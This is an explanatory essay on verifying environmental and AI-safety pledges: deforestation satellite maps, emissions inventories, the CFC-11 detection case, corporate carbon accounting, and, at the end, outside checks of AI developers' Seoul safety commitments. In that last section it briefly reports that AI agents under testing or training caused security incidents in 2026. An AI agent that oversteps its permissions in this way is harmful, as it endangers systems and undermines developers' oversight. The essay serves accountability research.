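| A company harvests and replants a plantation | 25 | 0 | 0 |
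| Ranchers turn primary forest into pasture | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Someone clears primary forest, then abandons it | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Ranchers turn regrown forest into pasture | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total, in square kilometres | 100 | 40 | 35 |

PRODES is closest to the last column. INPE counts any complete removal of primary forest, whatever the land is used for later, and keeps the clearing on the map even if trees return. Some of the burned area would also count if repeated fires had destroyed the whole canopy. The global assessments define deforestation as permanent conversion, which is harder to see because an image taken just after felling cannot show what the owner will do with the land.

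The differences are smaller in practice, but still considerable. Censipam, a federal monitoring agency, recorded 5,480 square kilometres of cleared primary forest in calendar year 2025 in the Legal Amazon, the nine-state region that PRODES covers. Including cleared regrowth, its total was 6,737 square kilometres. MapBiomas' *RAD 2025 Destaques* (2026) gives 5,201 square kilometres of cleared native vegetation there in the same year. This is less than Censipam's figure for primary forest alone, although native vegetation is the broader category, so detection methods must account for part of the gap.

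INPE's own systems also give different totals. The DETER alerts for August 2025 to July 2026 covered 2,874 square kilometres, according to *Desmatamento na Amazônia cai 36,87% no último ano* (Brandão, 2026). The PRODES estimate for the same twelve months was 3,335 square kilometres, 16% higher, according to INPE's *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2026 é de 3.335 km²* (2026). A year earlier, the PRODES estimate was 29% higher than the alerts. Both systems recorded a large fall, but the gap between them varies, so adding a fixed percentage to an alert total can't reliably produce the official one.

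As with baselines, a government can pick the most flattering total unless it commits to one definition and one data source in advance.

### Clearing where the map does not look

A map can also become less accurate because people know how others use it. In 2008 the Brazilian government began matching PRODES clearings with property records and penalising the owners. Municipalities with a lot of clearing also faced limits on credit. *Are Brazil's Deforesters Avoiding Detection?* (Richards, Arima and colleagues, 2016) compared PRODES with the Global Forest Change maps before and after this change.

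From 2002 to 2008 the two sources agreed closely, averaging about 19,000 and 20,000 square kilometres a year. From 2009 to 2013 PRODES averaged about 5,000 and the global maps about 10,000. The gap was widest in northern Mato Grosso and north-eastern Pará, where valuable land gave owners a strong reason to keep clearing and many had hired mapping experts to register their farms. Richards and colleagues used the global maps as a guide to what PRODES would otherwise have shown, and estimated that it missed nearly 9,000 square kilometres after 2008.

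Much of the gap comes from INPE's rules for what to count. Each year the global maps showed 5,000 to 6,000 square kilometres of loss in plots smaller than 6.25 hectares, and about 2,500 on land that PRODES already treated as cleared. But these rules were the same before 2008, so they alone can't explain why the two sources diverged afterwards. The divergence would make sense if owners had shifted their clearing to small plots and regrown forest. A change in how well the global maps detected small clearings might also explain it, though separate satellite records of fires followed the global maps more closely than they followed PRODES. Richards and colleagues describe some of their evidence as suggestive.

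They recommend using better images and keeping the scientific survey separate from the tool that triggers penalties. INPE has since adopted finer images and publishes data on clearings between 1 and 6.25 hectares. But it still leaves these clearings out of the official Amazon deforestation rate and, as Almeida and colleagues explain, advises against using them to judge whether a farm complies. A rancher can therefore clear five hectares without failing a compliance check, even though the satellite images show the clearing.

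Logging and fire may also thin a forest while leaving enough canopy for the area to still count as forest in a survey. The Glasgow declaration covers land degradation as well as forest loss. Imazon (2026), a Brazilian research institute with its own alert system, detected 309 square kilometres of clearing and 94 of degradation in the Legal Amazon in June 2026. Pará had the most clearing, but 88% of the degradation was in Mato Grosso. A check of clearing alone would have understated the damage in Mato Grosso.

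### From a plot to an owner

To connect a clearing with a person, investigators lay the satellite map over property boundaries. In Brazil they use the Rural Environmental Registry (CAR), in which owners often declare their own boundaries without an official survey. The entries can be so inaccurate that *Malha Fundiária* (2026), a national map of land tenure, filters out inconsistent ones. An owner can also draw a boundary that leaves out the land he cleared.

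INPE allows a tolerance of 60 metres at the edges to protect honest owners from small mapping errors. If a clearing lies mostly on a neighbour's land and crosses the boundary by no more than 60 metres, it doesn't count against the farm. Along one kilometre of boundary, this could excuse up to six hectares of clearing, so investigators lose some real cases.

A clearing on a known farm may still break no promise, because each rule has its own cutoff date and minimum size. The agreements that Brazilian slaughterhouses have signed with prosecutors exclude farms in the Amazon with clearings of more than 6.25 hectares since 22 July 2008. The European Union's rule on deforestation applies to land cleared after 31 December 2020, and INPE's map for that rule uses a minimum of half a hectare. A rancher who cleared four hectares in 2022 therefore complies with the slaughterhouse agreements but not with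 the EU rule, while one who cleared 100 hectares in 2015 complies only with the EU rule.

Satellite images also cannot show whether clearing is legal, and PRODES maps include both legal and illegal clearing. This limits the use of satellites for checking Brazil's official target of zero deforestation by 2030, which means ending illegal clearing and compensating for permitted clearing, according to Veja's *Desmatamento cai ao menor nível desde 1988 na Amazônia e no Cerrado*. To check the target, an outsider needs clearing permits and evidence of the compensation. Public authorities hold or issue many of these records, so the outsider depends partly on evidence from the governments being checked.

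### From an owner to a buyer

Checking a company's pledge also requires tracing the goods it buys back to the farm. Cattle are hard to trace because an animal may live on several farms. A calf can grow up on newly cleared land, move to another ranch and then fatten on a third, which sells it to a slaughterhouse. If the slaughterhouse checks only the last ranch, it will miss the clearing on the first, even if PRODES recorded it.

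Suppose a slaughterhouse buys 1,000 cattle from ranches with no recent clearing, but 600 of them came to those ranches from other farms. If a fifth of those 600 grew up on newly cleared land, the company has broken its promise on 120 cattle, and none of them appear as violations in its records. To find them, it would need the movement history of each animal or herd, but it has no contract with the ranchers who sell to its direct suppliers.

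Crops are hard to trace to a farm once they have been mixed in storage. A trader may buy soy from a cooperative whose silo combines grain from many farms. If 20 farms deliver 1,000 tonnes and 50 tonnes come from newly cleared land, the loads that leave the silo contain on average about 5% soy from that land. The trader can pay to keep deliveries apart. Or it can sell only as much soy under a clean label as it bought from farms without newly cleared land, but the beans in any one shipment may still come from cleared land.

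Better tracing would often help enforcement more than better images. Suppose a map finds 85% of clearings and investigators can connect 30% of those to a buyer, which gives them a buyer's name for about 26% of all clearings. A perfect map would raise this only to 30%, while connecting 60% of the detected clearings would raise it to 51%. These figures are invented, but improving tracing helps more wherever detection is already good and tracing is poor.

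### The EU rule on plot coordinates

The EU Deforestation Regulation tries to make sellers link their goods to the land where they were produced. It covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy and wood, and many products made from them. The company that first places such goods on the EU market must show that they are deforestation-free and comply with the laws of the country where they were produced. It must collect the geographical coordinates of every plot involved, according to Mondaq's *EU Legislator's Amendment To The EUDR*, assess the risk and file a statement in a central system.

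An investigator would normally have to prove that a shipment from a mixed silo contained soy from cleared land. Under the regulation, the trader must instead name every farm that supplied the silo, or the shipment does not qualify.

To judge a plot, authorities also need to know what it looked like on 31 December 2020. INPE made a map for this purpose with 10-metre images and a minimum area of half a hectare. The sharper map showed that some land PRODES had recorded as cleared between 2021 and 2024 was already clear by the end of 2020, so INPE had to adjust the later surveys (INPE, 2025). Without that correction, some farmers could have failed the EU test because of clearing done before the cutoff date.

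The coordinates declared for a shipment can still be false. A satellite can show that a declared plot has had no recent clearing, but not that the soy in a ship's hold grew there. Authorities can compare the declared quantity with what the land could plausibly produce. If a plot normally yields about 350 tonnes, a claim of 1,000 tonnes is suspicious, but a claim of 300 tonnes is plausible even if the soy came from a newly cleared field next door. Finding that kind of fraud takes delivery records, inspections or informants.

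The regulation was also due to apply from 30 December 2024, but the EU has postponed it twice, by a year each time. The Standard's *EU anti-deforestation law delayed for second year* attributes the second delay to computer systems that could not handle the expected volume of data, and to trading partners and industry groups who objected that they were not ready. The revision that introduced this delay also reduced the paperwork. Companies further down the supply chain no longer file their own statements, and The National Law Review's *What to Expect on the EU Deforestation-Free Regulation in 2026* (2026) notes that micro and small operators need only a one-off, simplified declaration.

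At the start of December 2026, the EU's deforestation law was due to apply to large and medium companies from 30 December and to micro and small businesses from 30 June 2027, according to Matheson's *EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026). National governments will enforce it, and some were still writing the laws they need to do so. Ireland's bill proposes fines of up to €10 million or 4% of a company's EU turnover.

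The EU is a major source of the demand that drives tropical deforestation (Zantow, 2026, *How the EU Deforestation Policy Could Reduce Forest Loss Around the World*), so the rule could affect many farms. But it applies only to goods that enter or leave the EU market. A trader with enough soy from older fields could send that soy to Europe, file correct coordinates for all of it, and sell the soy from new clearings elsewhere.

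## How emissions are counted, and how outsiders check the count

No instrument measures everything a country emits in a year, so governments calculate the total, mostly from records of fuel, livestock, land and waste. The result, called an emissions inventory, combines estimates of the greenhouse gases from each kind of source. Anyone checking a climate promise has to start from this inventory, which comes from the government that made the promise.

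### Activity data and emission factors

For most sources, the calculation multiplies two numbers:

emissions = activity data × emission factor.

Activity data measure how much of a human activity took place. Examples in the 2019 *Glossary* of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that writes the inventory guidelines, include energy use, metal production, land areas and fertiliser use. The emission factor is the amount of gas released per unit of activity. Burning a tonne of hard coal releases about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a country that burns 10 million tonnes of it reports about 24 million tonnes.

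The guidelines offer three levels of detail, called tiers. *Introduction* (Garg, Kainou and Pulles, 2006), the opening chapter of the energy guidelines, describes them for burning fuel. At Tier 1, a government multiplies the fuel in its national statistics by average factors that the IPCC supplies. Tier 2 uses similar statistics but with factors for the country's own fuels and equipment. Tier 3 uses detailed models or measurements at individual plants. A government can mix tiers, and usually puts the most effort into its largest sources. The IPCC also recommends using a better national method where one exists, as long as it is transparent and documented.

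Tier 1 is often good enough for carbon dioxide from fuel, because nearly all the carbon in a fuel becomes carbon dioxide whatever the furnace or engine. Emissions of methane and nitrous oxide depend on the equipment and how people run and maintain it, but Tier 1 applies one average factor to thousands of dissimilar machines.

Buyers, sellers and governments also record fuel quantities, and they want accurate figures because prices and taxes depend on them. For this reason, activity data such as fuel quantities are expected to be more reliable than emission factors, according to IPCC's *Uncertainties* (2019). The guidelines include a cross-check called the Reference Approach, which starts from the supply of fuel. Suppose a country mines 50 million tonnes of coal, imports 20 million and exports 10 million, with no change in stocks. It should have burned about 60 million tonnes. If the recorded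 use by power stations, factories and homes adds up to only 55 million, the difference needs explaining. An outsider can check the import figure against the trade statistics of the countries that sold the coal.

Countries need shared counting rules as much as accurate records. Drivers near a border may buy petrol in one country and burn it in another. Garg and colleagues tell governments to count fuel where it is sold, because neighbouring countries could otherwise count the same fuel twice or not at all.

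### How uncertain the total is

Inventory compilers express uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. For a product of two unrelated quantities, the percentage uncertainties combine as

U = √(U₁² + U₂²),

where U₁ is the uncertainty of the activity data and U₂ that of the emission factor.

If burning fuel has an uncertainty of 2% in the activity data and 5% in the factor, the combined uncertainty is √(4 + 25), or about 5.4%. The GHG Management Institute's *Uncertainty*, a training course for inventory reviewers, gives 2 to 3% as the random error of energy statistics in countries that collect them rigorously. If a farm or a leaking gas network has an uncertainty of 5% in the activity data and 50% in the factor, the combined uncertainty is √(25 + 2,500), or about 50%. Counting the cows or the valves perfectly would barely change that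 figure, while halving the error in the factor would cut it to about 25%. The rule is reliable only for uncertainties below about 30%, so the 50% figure is approximate.

To combine the uncertainties of different sources, compilers square each one in tonnes, add the squares and take the square root. If fuel contributes 900 tonnes and the farm 100, the uncertainties are about 48 and 50 tonnes, and the combined uncertainty is about 70 tonnes, or 7% of the total. About half of the variance comes from the farm, which emits a tenth of the gas.

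Real inventories show the same contrast. The IPCC works through Finland's 2018 submission as an example:

| Source in Finland | Gas | Million tonnes (CO₂ equivalent) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and other solid fuels in energy industries | Carbon dioxide | 9.0 | 2% |
| Diesel in road transport | Carbon dioxide | 7.8 | 2% |
| Oil and gas operations | Methane | 0.03 | 103% |
| Soils, direct emissions | Nitrous oxide | 3.0 | 55% |
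| Existing forest | Carbon dioxide | −35.8 | 30% |

Methane from oil and gas hardly matters in Finland, but it would in a country that produces a lot of gas. Finland's main difficulty is its forests, which absorb carbon dioxide and so count as negative emissions. A 30% error on 35.8 million tonnes is 10.7 million tonnes, a third of the country's net total of 31.7 million, which is uncertain by 44%. In the United Kingdom, where land use adds almost nothing to the total, the government puts the uncertainty for 2024 at 2.6%, according to Gaia Company's *UK carbon emissions statistics*. So outsiders can judge a net target much more confidently in some countries than in others.

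These ranges cover only random error. If a compiler forgets a source, the reported total will be too low and the range won't reflect the omission. In *Uncertainties*, the earlier edition of the same guidance, Frey, Penman and colleagues (2006) assume that compilers have already removed any bias they know about, and describe uncertainty analysis as mainly a way to decide which estimates to improve. It was not designed to settle whether a government broke a promise, and if a country misses its target by 3%, the gap may be well within the margin of error.

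### Why a trend can be firmer than a level

Many climate targets promise a percentage cut from a base year, and some errors cancel in that comparison. Suppose a country has only one source of emissions, whose activity falls from 100 units to 80. The government uses an emission factor of 1 tonne per unit, but the true factor is 1.5. It reports a fall from 100 tonnes to 80 when emissions really fell from 150 to 120, but the cut is 20% either way.

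Errors in activity data don't cancel, because a mistake in this year's count is usually unrelated to the mistake in the base year's. With a 5% error in each year, the uncertainty of the trend is 0.8 × √2 × 5, or about 5.7 percentage points. The country can say that its emissions fell by between 14% and 26%, although it knows their level only to within 50%.

Errors cancel less fully when a country has several sources that change at different rates. Suppose the country in the example also has a gas network, whose leaks the government puts at 100 tonnes in both years, and the fuel factor is correct. The reported total falls from 200 tonnes to 180, or 10%. If the leaks are really 150 tonnes, the true total falls from 250 to 230, or 8%.

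The reported trend can be wrong if the true emission factor changes while the government keeps using the old one. Imagine 100 gas wells that leak 10 tonnes each a year. The owner closes 20, and the inventory shows a fall from 1,000 tonnes to 800. But if the remaining wells have aged and now leak 14 tonnes each, real emissions have risen to 1,120. Using the same factor every year makes a trend look smooth and hides both neglect and improvement.

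In the IPCC example, Finland's net emissions were about 45% below the base year, but the cut could be anywhere from about 10% to 79%. The range is this wide largely because the compilers treat errors in the forest estimates as unrelated from one year to another. By comparison, the UK's cut between 1990 and 2024 lies between 50% and 55%.

Governments also revise old figures when they find a better method. The UK government's *UK greenhouse gas emissions statistics* describes a change to its landfill model, which had used household and employment figures to work back from 1997 and estimate the waste buried from 1990 to 1996. An external review found that this did not follow the IPCC guidelines, so the government switched to data on economic output. The change affects 1990, the baseline for the UK's progress. Such a revision can move a country closer to its target or further from it even if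 current emissions stay the same, so outsiders need the published methods as well as the totals.

### What countries report and what reviewers may do

Parties to the Paris Agreement file a biennial transparency report, with an emissions inventory and an account of progress towards the national target. The first reports were due by the end of 2024. Two months after that deadline, 105 parties had filed, according to *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC* (Pingault and Martius, 2025). *Transparency Outlook*, from PATPA, a partnership that helps countries with their reporting, gives a later figure of 130, including 88 from developing countries.

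The treaty's compliance committee found in July 2026 that 14 parties had not submitted all their mandatory reports and 45 had not communicated their new national targets, according to UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026), a notice from the UN climate secretariat. A missing report is not always a breach, since the least developed countries and small island states may file at their discretion. The committee can express concern and offer help, but it cannot fine countries. The United States left the agreement in January 2026 and is no longer subject to these duties.

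Each report then goes to a team of technical experts. In the first half of 2025 the secretariat completed 29 reviews with 225 experts, and 25 of the reviews included a country visit (EnviroNews Nigeria, *Technical reviews advance climate transparency, reporting capacity*). The teams worked with national officials on the inventory and on progress towards the target. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency* gives a total of 50 reviews for 2024 and 2025. PATPA lists another 32 planned for the first quarter of 2026, which would leave roughly 50 of the 130 reports for the rest of the year. The second round of reports is due by 31 December 2026, according to UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports*.

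Reviewers can check whether a government used the agreed methods, whether its tables are complete and whether its figures agree with each other. They can recommend corrections, identify where officials need training or money, and ask for explanations. Under the rules that governments adopted in Katowice in 2018, reviewers may not judge whether a national target is ambitious enough or whether domestic policies are adequate. They also may not question a developing country's decision to use the looser reporting rules that the agreement allows it.

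After the review, other governments can question the country in an open session. Andorra, Panama and Guyana were the first to be questioned this way, in June 2025. Governments must reconsider the review rules by 2028.

This process is good at finding mistakes in method but weaker at catching false inputs. If a ministry understates its cattle herd by a fifth and uses that number consistently, its tables will agree with each other and the reviewers will have little reason to object. They don't count cattle or put meters on pipelines themselves, so catching such an error requires evidence from outside the ministry.

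### Evidence from the air

Greenhouse gases leave a trace in the atmosphere that no government controls. Researchers measure the concentration of a gas at fixed stations and use weather data to work out where the air has been. They then estimate the emissions that would best explain the measurements, a method called atmospheric inversion.

Suppose a weather model shows that emissions of 1,000 tonnes a year from an industrial region would raise the concentration at a downwind station by 2 parts per trillion. If the station records 3 parts per trillion above the background, the region probably emits about 1,500 tonnes a year. Real calculations of this kind, called inversions, cover many regions and stations at once, and usually start from the official inventory and adjust it. Where there are few stations, the result stays close to the starting estimate, so it is hardly an independent check.

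Carbon dioxide emissions are hard to check with atmospheric measurements because plants and soils absorb and release far more of the gas than people do, and these flows change with the season and the weather. Methane also has natural sources, mainly wetlands. The UK and Switzerland publish comparisons between their inventories and atmospheric estimates, but in much of the world the measuring stations are too far apart to check a single country's total.

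Satellites can find individual methane leaks. Methane absorbs sunlight at particular infrared wavelengths, so a plume darkens the light that the ground reflects at those wavelengths. Analysts estimate how much methane the plume contains and divide by the time the wind needs to carry it away:

emission rate = mass in the plume × wind speed / plume length.

If a plume 2,000 metres long holds 500 kilograms and the wind blows at 3 metres a second, the source emits 0.75 kilograms a second, or 2.7 tonnes an hour. A 30% error in the wind speed causes a 30% error in the result.

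A satellite's resolution largely determines which methane leaks it can detect. The European TROPOMI instrument covers nearly the whole planet every day, but its pixels are about 5.5 by 7 kilometres and it detects only very large leaks, of roughly ten tonnes an hour or more. Satellites run by the Canadian company GHGSat have pixels about 25 metres wide and can detect leaks of 100 to 200 kilograms an hour in good conditions, but only where the company points them. Cloud, water and dark ground make detection harder for all of them.

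Small leaks can therefore add up to a large amount that no satellite detects. A thousand wells each leaking 10 kilograms an hour together emit ten tonnes an hour, yet none exceeds GHGSat's detection limit. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, built MethaneSAT partly to measure such diffuse emissions across whole gas fields. It launched the satellite in March 2024 and lost contact with it in June 2025.

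Researchers who measure methane carefully have often found more than governments report. In a 2018 study in *Science*, Ramón Alvarez and colleagues used ground measurements, checked against aircraft data, to estimate that the American oil and gas industry released 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015, about 60% more than the official inventory. They thought the inventory probably missed emissions from abnormal conditions, such as a stuck valve or a failed tank. In its 2025 methane tracker, the International Energy Agency estimated that the world's energy sector emits about 80% more methane than countries report. These gaps don't show that governments lied, because a country that follows the guidelines can still be far off if its emission factors are old or unrepresentative.

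### How the air gave away banned CFC-11

The clearest case of outsiders detecting a breach by measuring the atmosphere involves CFC-11, a chemical once used in insulating foam and cooling equipment. It damages the ozone layer and warms the climate. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, banned its production worldwide by 2010. Old foam and chillers still leak the gas, so emissions after 2010 did not in themselves breach the treaty, but they should have kept falling as the old stock ran down.

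Two independent networks measure CFC-11 far from any factory. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) analyses air from 12 sites, and an international research network called AGAGE takes measurements at five. Researchers estimate emissions by comparing how fast the gas should disappear without new emissions with how fast it does. If the air holds 5,000 units and sunlight destroys 2% a year, the amount should drop by 100 units in a year. If it drops by only 40, then 60 units were emitted that year.

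The decline in atmospheric CFC-11 slowed from 2013. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that emissions had risen and that someone was probably producing the chemical again. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) estimates that emissions averaged 56,000 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 and 69,000 in 2014–2018. Concentrations were higher in the northern hemisphere than in the southern, and the gap widened, which pointed to a northern source. In autumn, air at Mauna Loa in Hawaii that contained more CFC-11 also contained more of other industrial gases, and a weather model showed that emissions from eastern Asia could influence this air.

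Researchers combined measurements from two stations much nearer the source, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, with weather models that simulate how plumes travel. They traced the increase in CFC emissions mainly to Shandong, Hebei and neighbouring Chinese provinces, as they describe in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than before the rise, roughly half of the global increase.

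China inspected its industry in late 2018 and 2019 and announced tougher enforcement. The inspectors found some CFC-11 production, but far too little to explain the measurements. Even so, global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, between 2018 and 2019, to about the level of 2008–2012. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) examines the regional change using the same two Asian stations. Montzka and colleagues calculate that eastern China accounts for 60% of the global fall, give or take 30 percentage points. The fall came too early for the pandemic to have caused it, and they think enforcement in China and elsewhere probably explains it.

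Here again, the change in emissions is known with a smaller margin of error than the total. The estimate for 2019 is 52,000 tonnes, give or take 10,000, partly because nobody knows exactly how long CFC-11 survives in the air. The error from this is much the same in both years, so the fall of 18,000 tonnes is uncertain by only 6,000.

About half of the increase came from places that nobody has identified. Researchers could trace the rest only to a region and, in effect, a government, not to a factory. This was enough for a treaty between governments, but it would not be enough to check a company's pledge. Researchers also could not measure production directly, because most new CFC-11 probably went into foam, which releases it slowly. Montzka and colleagues estimate that unreported production was between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year, and that it made the stock in foam 90,000 to 725,000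 tonnes larger by the start of 2020. The rise had been under way for about five years before anyone published evidence of it.

The CFC-11 case was unusually favourable for outside checking because the gas has no significant natural source, the treaty had banned its production outright, and two networks had measured it since the 1970s. Even so, the stations could not cover the whole world. According to the University of Bristol, the treaty's parties began to extend atmospheric monitoring in key regions as a result.

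A comparable breach of a carbon dioxide target would be much harder to detect, because emissions are legal up to the target, natural processes also emit and absorb huge amounts of the gas, and the excess might be only a few per cent.

### What companies count

Companies usually count their emissions using the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a standard developed by the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, a business association. It divides emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers what the company itself releases, for example from its boilers and lorries. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity, heat and steam it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its value chain, from suppliers' factories to customers' use of the product.

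The standard leaves companies important choices, such as whether to count emissions by ownership share or count only those from sites they operate. If another firm runs an oil field that emits 1 million tonnes a year, a company that owns 40% of the field would report 400,000 tonnes under the first method and none under the second.

Scope 2 also has two methods, location-based and market-based, and the standard calls for many companies to report both. Suppose a company uses 100 million kilowatt-hours from a grid that emits 0.4 kilograms for each. Its location-based figure is 40,000 tonnes. If it buys wind farm certificates for all of that power, its market-based figure is zero, although it still draws the same electricity from the grid. A company can therefore meet a target that relies on the market-based figure without using less energy.

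Scope 3 figures are the least reliable. Many companies estimate them by multiplying what they spend by an average emissions factor, because their suppliers can't provide measurements. A firm that spends $10 million on steel at 2 kilograms per dollar reports 20,000 tonnes. If the price of steel rises by 20% and the firm buys the same amount, it reports 24,000. If it switches to a cleaner mill at the same price, the figure doesn't change.

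Adding company accounts together doesn't produce a national total either. The steelmaker's Scope 1 emissions are part of the car maker's Scope 3, so the same tonne appears in both. The double counting is deliberate, because it shows each company which emissions it can influence, but it means a national inventory can't be used to check the companies' figures.

When someone outside the company checks its emissions figures, they usually provide only limited assurance. The assurer asks questions, compares figures and tests some records, then states that it found nothing to suggest a material error. Reasonable assurance requires much more testing and a positive opinion, as in an audit of financial accounts. In both cases, the company normally chooses and pays the assurer.

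If the threshold for a material error is 5%, a company that reports 1 million tonnes could be wrong by 40,000 tonnes and still receive a clean statement. An error of that size could conceal a full year's missed cut if the company had promised to cut its emissions by 4% a year.

The United States has mostly not made the expected move from voluntary to mandatory emissions reporting. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule that would have made many large listed companies disclose their Scope 1 and 2 emissions, but not Scope 3, if these were material. The commission suspended the rule a month later while opponents challenged it in court, and stopped defending it in March 2025. In September 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to end most of the programme under which thousands of large plants report their emissions each year. By contrast, a 2023 California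 law requires companies that do business in the state and have revenue above $1 billion to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2026 and Scope 3 from 2027, with outside assurance.

The European Union has sharply cut back its reporting law. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 would have covered about 50,000 companies. In 2025 the EU delayed it for most of them by two years, and in December negotiators agreed to limit it to companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million. They also dropped the plan to move from limited to reasonable assurance.

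### How much rests on self-reporting

Every figure in these systems starts with the party that made the promise, but the number of other people whose records would contradict a false figure varies. Garg and colleagues put the energy sector at over 90% of carbon dioxide emissions and 75% of all greenhouse gas emissions in a typical developed country. Most of that comes from burning fuel, and there are records of the fuel being mined, shipped, taxed and sold. A government that wanted to understate these emissions would have to falsify several sets of accounts, some of them in other countries.

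Outsiders rely much more on the government's own choice of emission factors for the remaining quarter, mainly farms, waste and industrial processes, and for methane leaks within the energy sector. Independent measurements of these sources are patchy, and where they differ from the inventory they rarely show who is at fault. Forest sinks add another large uncertainty in countries like Finland. Company accounts depend even more on the company, particularly for Scope 3, where it often picks the method, the data and the assurer.

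The shared standard lets a critic redo the calculation and point to the number that looks wrong, though it doesn't make any of these figures true. AI companies could also agree on a common method for assessing risk, but they would still have no equivalent of the fuel trade's records, which other people keep for their own purposes and which make a false total hard to sustain.

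## What outsiders can learn about an AI developer's safety practice

Outsiders can read the safety documents AI developers publish, test the models they release, and see satellite images of the data centres where they train those models. Only the developers' staff and the people they choose to let in can see any other evidence about their safety work. Checking the Seoul commitments requires all of these kinds of evidence, so outsiders can check some clauses fairly well and others hardly at all.

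### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

The table starts with the promise to publish a framework and then follows the eight numbered paragraphs in AGORA's copy of the text. The last column covers what is known to staff and to anyone the company admits in confidence, such as an embedded assessor.

| Promise | Published documents | Tests of a released model | Known only inside |
|---|---|---|---|
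| Publish a safety framework | Whether it exists and what it contains | Nothing | Whether staff use it |
| I. Assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | The results a company chooses to publish | Dangerous abilities that the assessment missed | Tests of unreleased models, and how hard the testers tried |
| II. Set thresholds and check for breaches | The thresholds, with reasons and examples | Whether a released model seems close to one | How close an unreleased model came |
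| III. Explain how safeguards will keep risk below the thresholds | The planned safeguards | Whether some safeguards hold under attack | Security of model weights, and safeguards on internal use |
| IV. Go ahead only if the remaining risk stays below the thresholds | The conditions for stopping | Signs that a release was a mistake | Whether the decision followed the framework |
| V. Keep investing in risk assessment | Published research | Nothing | Budgets, staff and computing time |
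| VI. Assign roles and resources | Named committees and posts | Nothing | Whether those people can overrule executives |
| VII. Be open with the public and, for sensitive details, with governments | The disclosures themselves | Behaviour that contradicts them | What the company withheld, and why |
| VIII. Explain how outsiders take part | The explanation | Nothing | Whether their advice changed anything |

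Published documents cover every promise, but most of these documents describe what a company plans to do. Tests of a released model give some evidence of what the company did, but only for the half of the promises that affect how the model behaves.

Companies often use a model internally before they release it, and they never release some models. Outsiders can't test unreleased models, although agents that companies were testing or training caused several security incidents in 2026. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, needed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to take part in its pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside developers, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

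The evidence on paragraph IV is thin even when a company behaves well. If a developer finds that a model is too dangerous and cancels it, outsiders may see nothing, or only a gap between releases, which they would also see if the model had simply performed badly. If the developer releases the model, they see the release but not the discussion before it. A company that gives up a lot to keep this promise may therefore get no credit unless it publishes what happened.

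### What the published frameworks contain

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check. Twenty companies had signed by December 2025, the original 16 and four that joined later. Twelve had published a framework, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the documents. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on a device. The deadline was the Paris summit in February 2025, so an outsider could establish online that these companies had missed it.

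Outsiders can also check what the frameworks contain, though this takes longer. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which of the 12 frameworks include each of nine elements. All 12 describe safeguards for released models, 11 cover the security of model weights, and nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protection. Nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development.

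Paragraph IV of the Seoul text calls for conditions for halting both development and release. The frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had both. Cohere's had neither. Naver's, Amazon's and xAI's had conditions only for halting release, while Magic's and NVIDIA's had them only for halting development. Anyone who read the frameworks could therefore see that half of them fell short of the Seoul text, even without knowing whether any company had followed its own rules.

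That count is also out of date. In July 2026, reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had since weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause near danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). All four are among the six companies with both halting conditions.

The presence of an element in a framework is weak evidence of how firmly the company commits to it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the firmness of commitments by the same 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for SaferAI, a research organisation. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, which they drew up from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A promise that a company "will" do something earned a higher score than a statement that it "may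 consider" doing it. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed every score.

Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the benchmark is the practice of industries with decades of experience. But a framework that combined the best provision any company had adopted on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with methods already in use. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third, and the paper discloses this conflict of interest.

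### What the scorecards measure

Several groups have used evidence of this kind to score developers. The Midas Project, a campaign group, launched its Seoul Commitment Tracker on the opening day of the Paris summit. The group graded the 16 original signatories on their written policies and on any evidence of how they applied them. Most of them, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise, according to the group's press release, which Journal of Cyber Policy published as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

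The rubric that Wang and colleagues built for the earlier White House commitments is easier to reproduce. They took all 30 indicators directly from the text of the commitments. Two authors independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements. The 16 companies averaged 53%, ranging from 13.3% for Apple (four of 30 points) to 83.3% for OpenAI (25 points).

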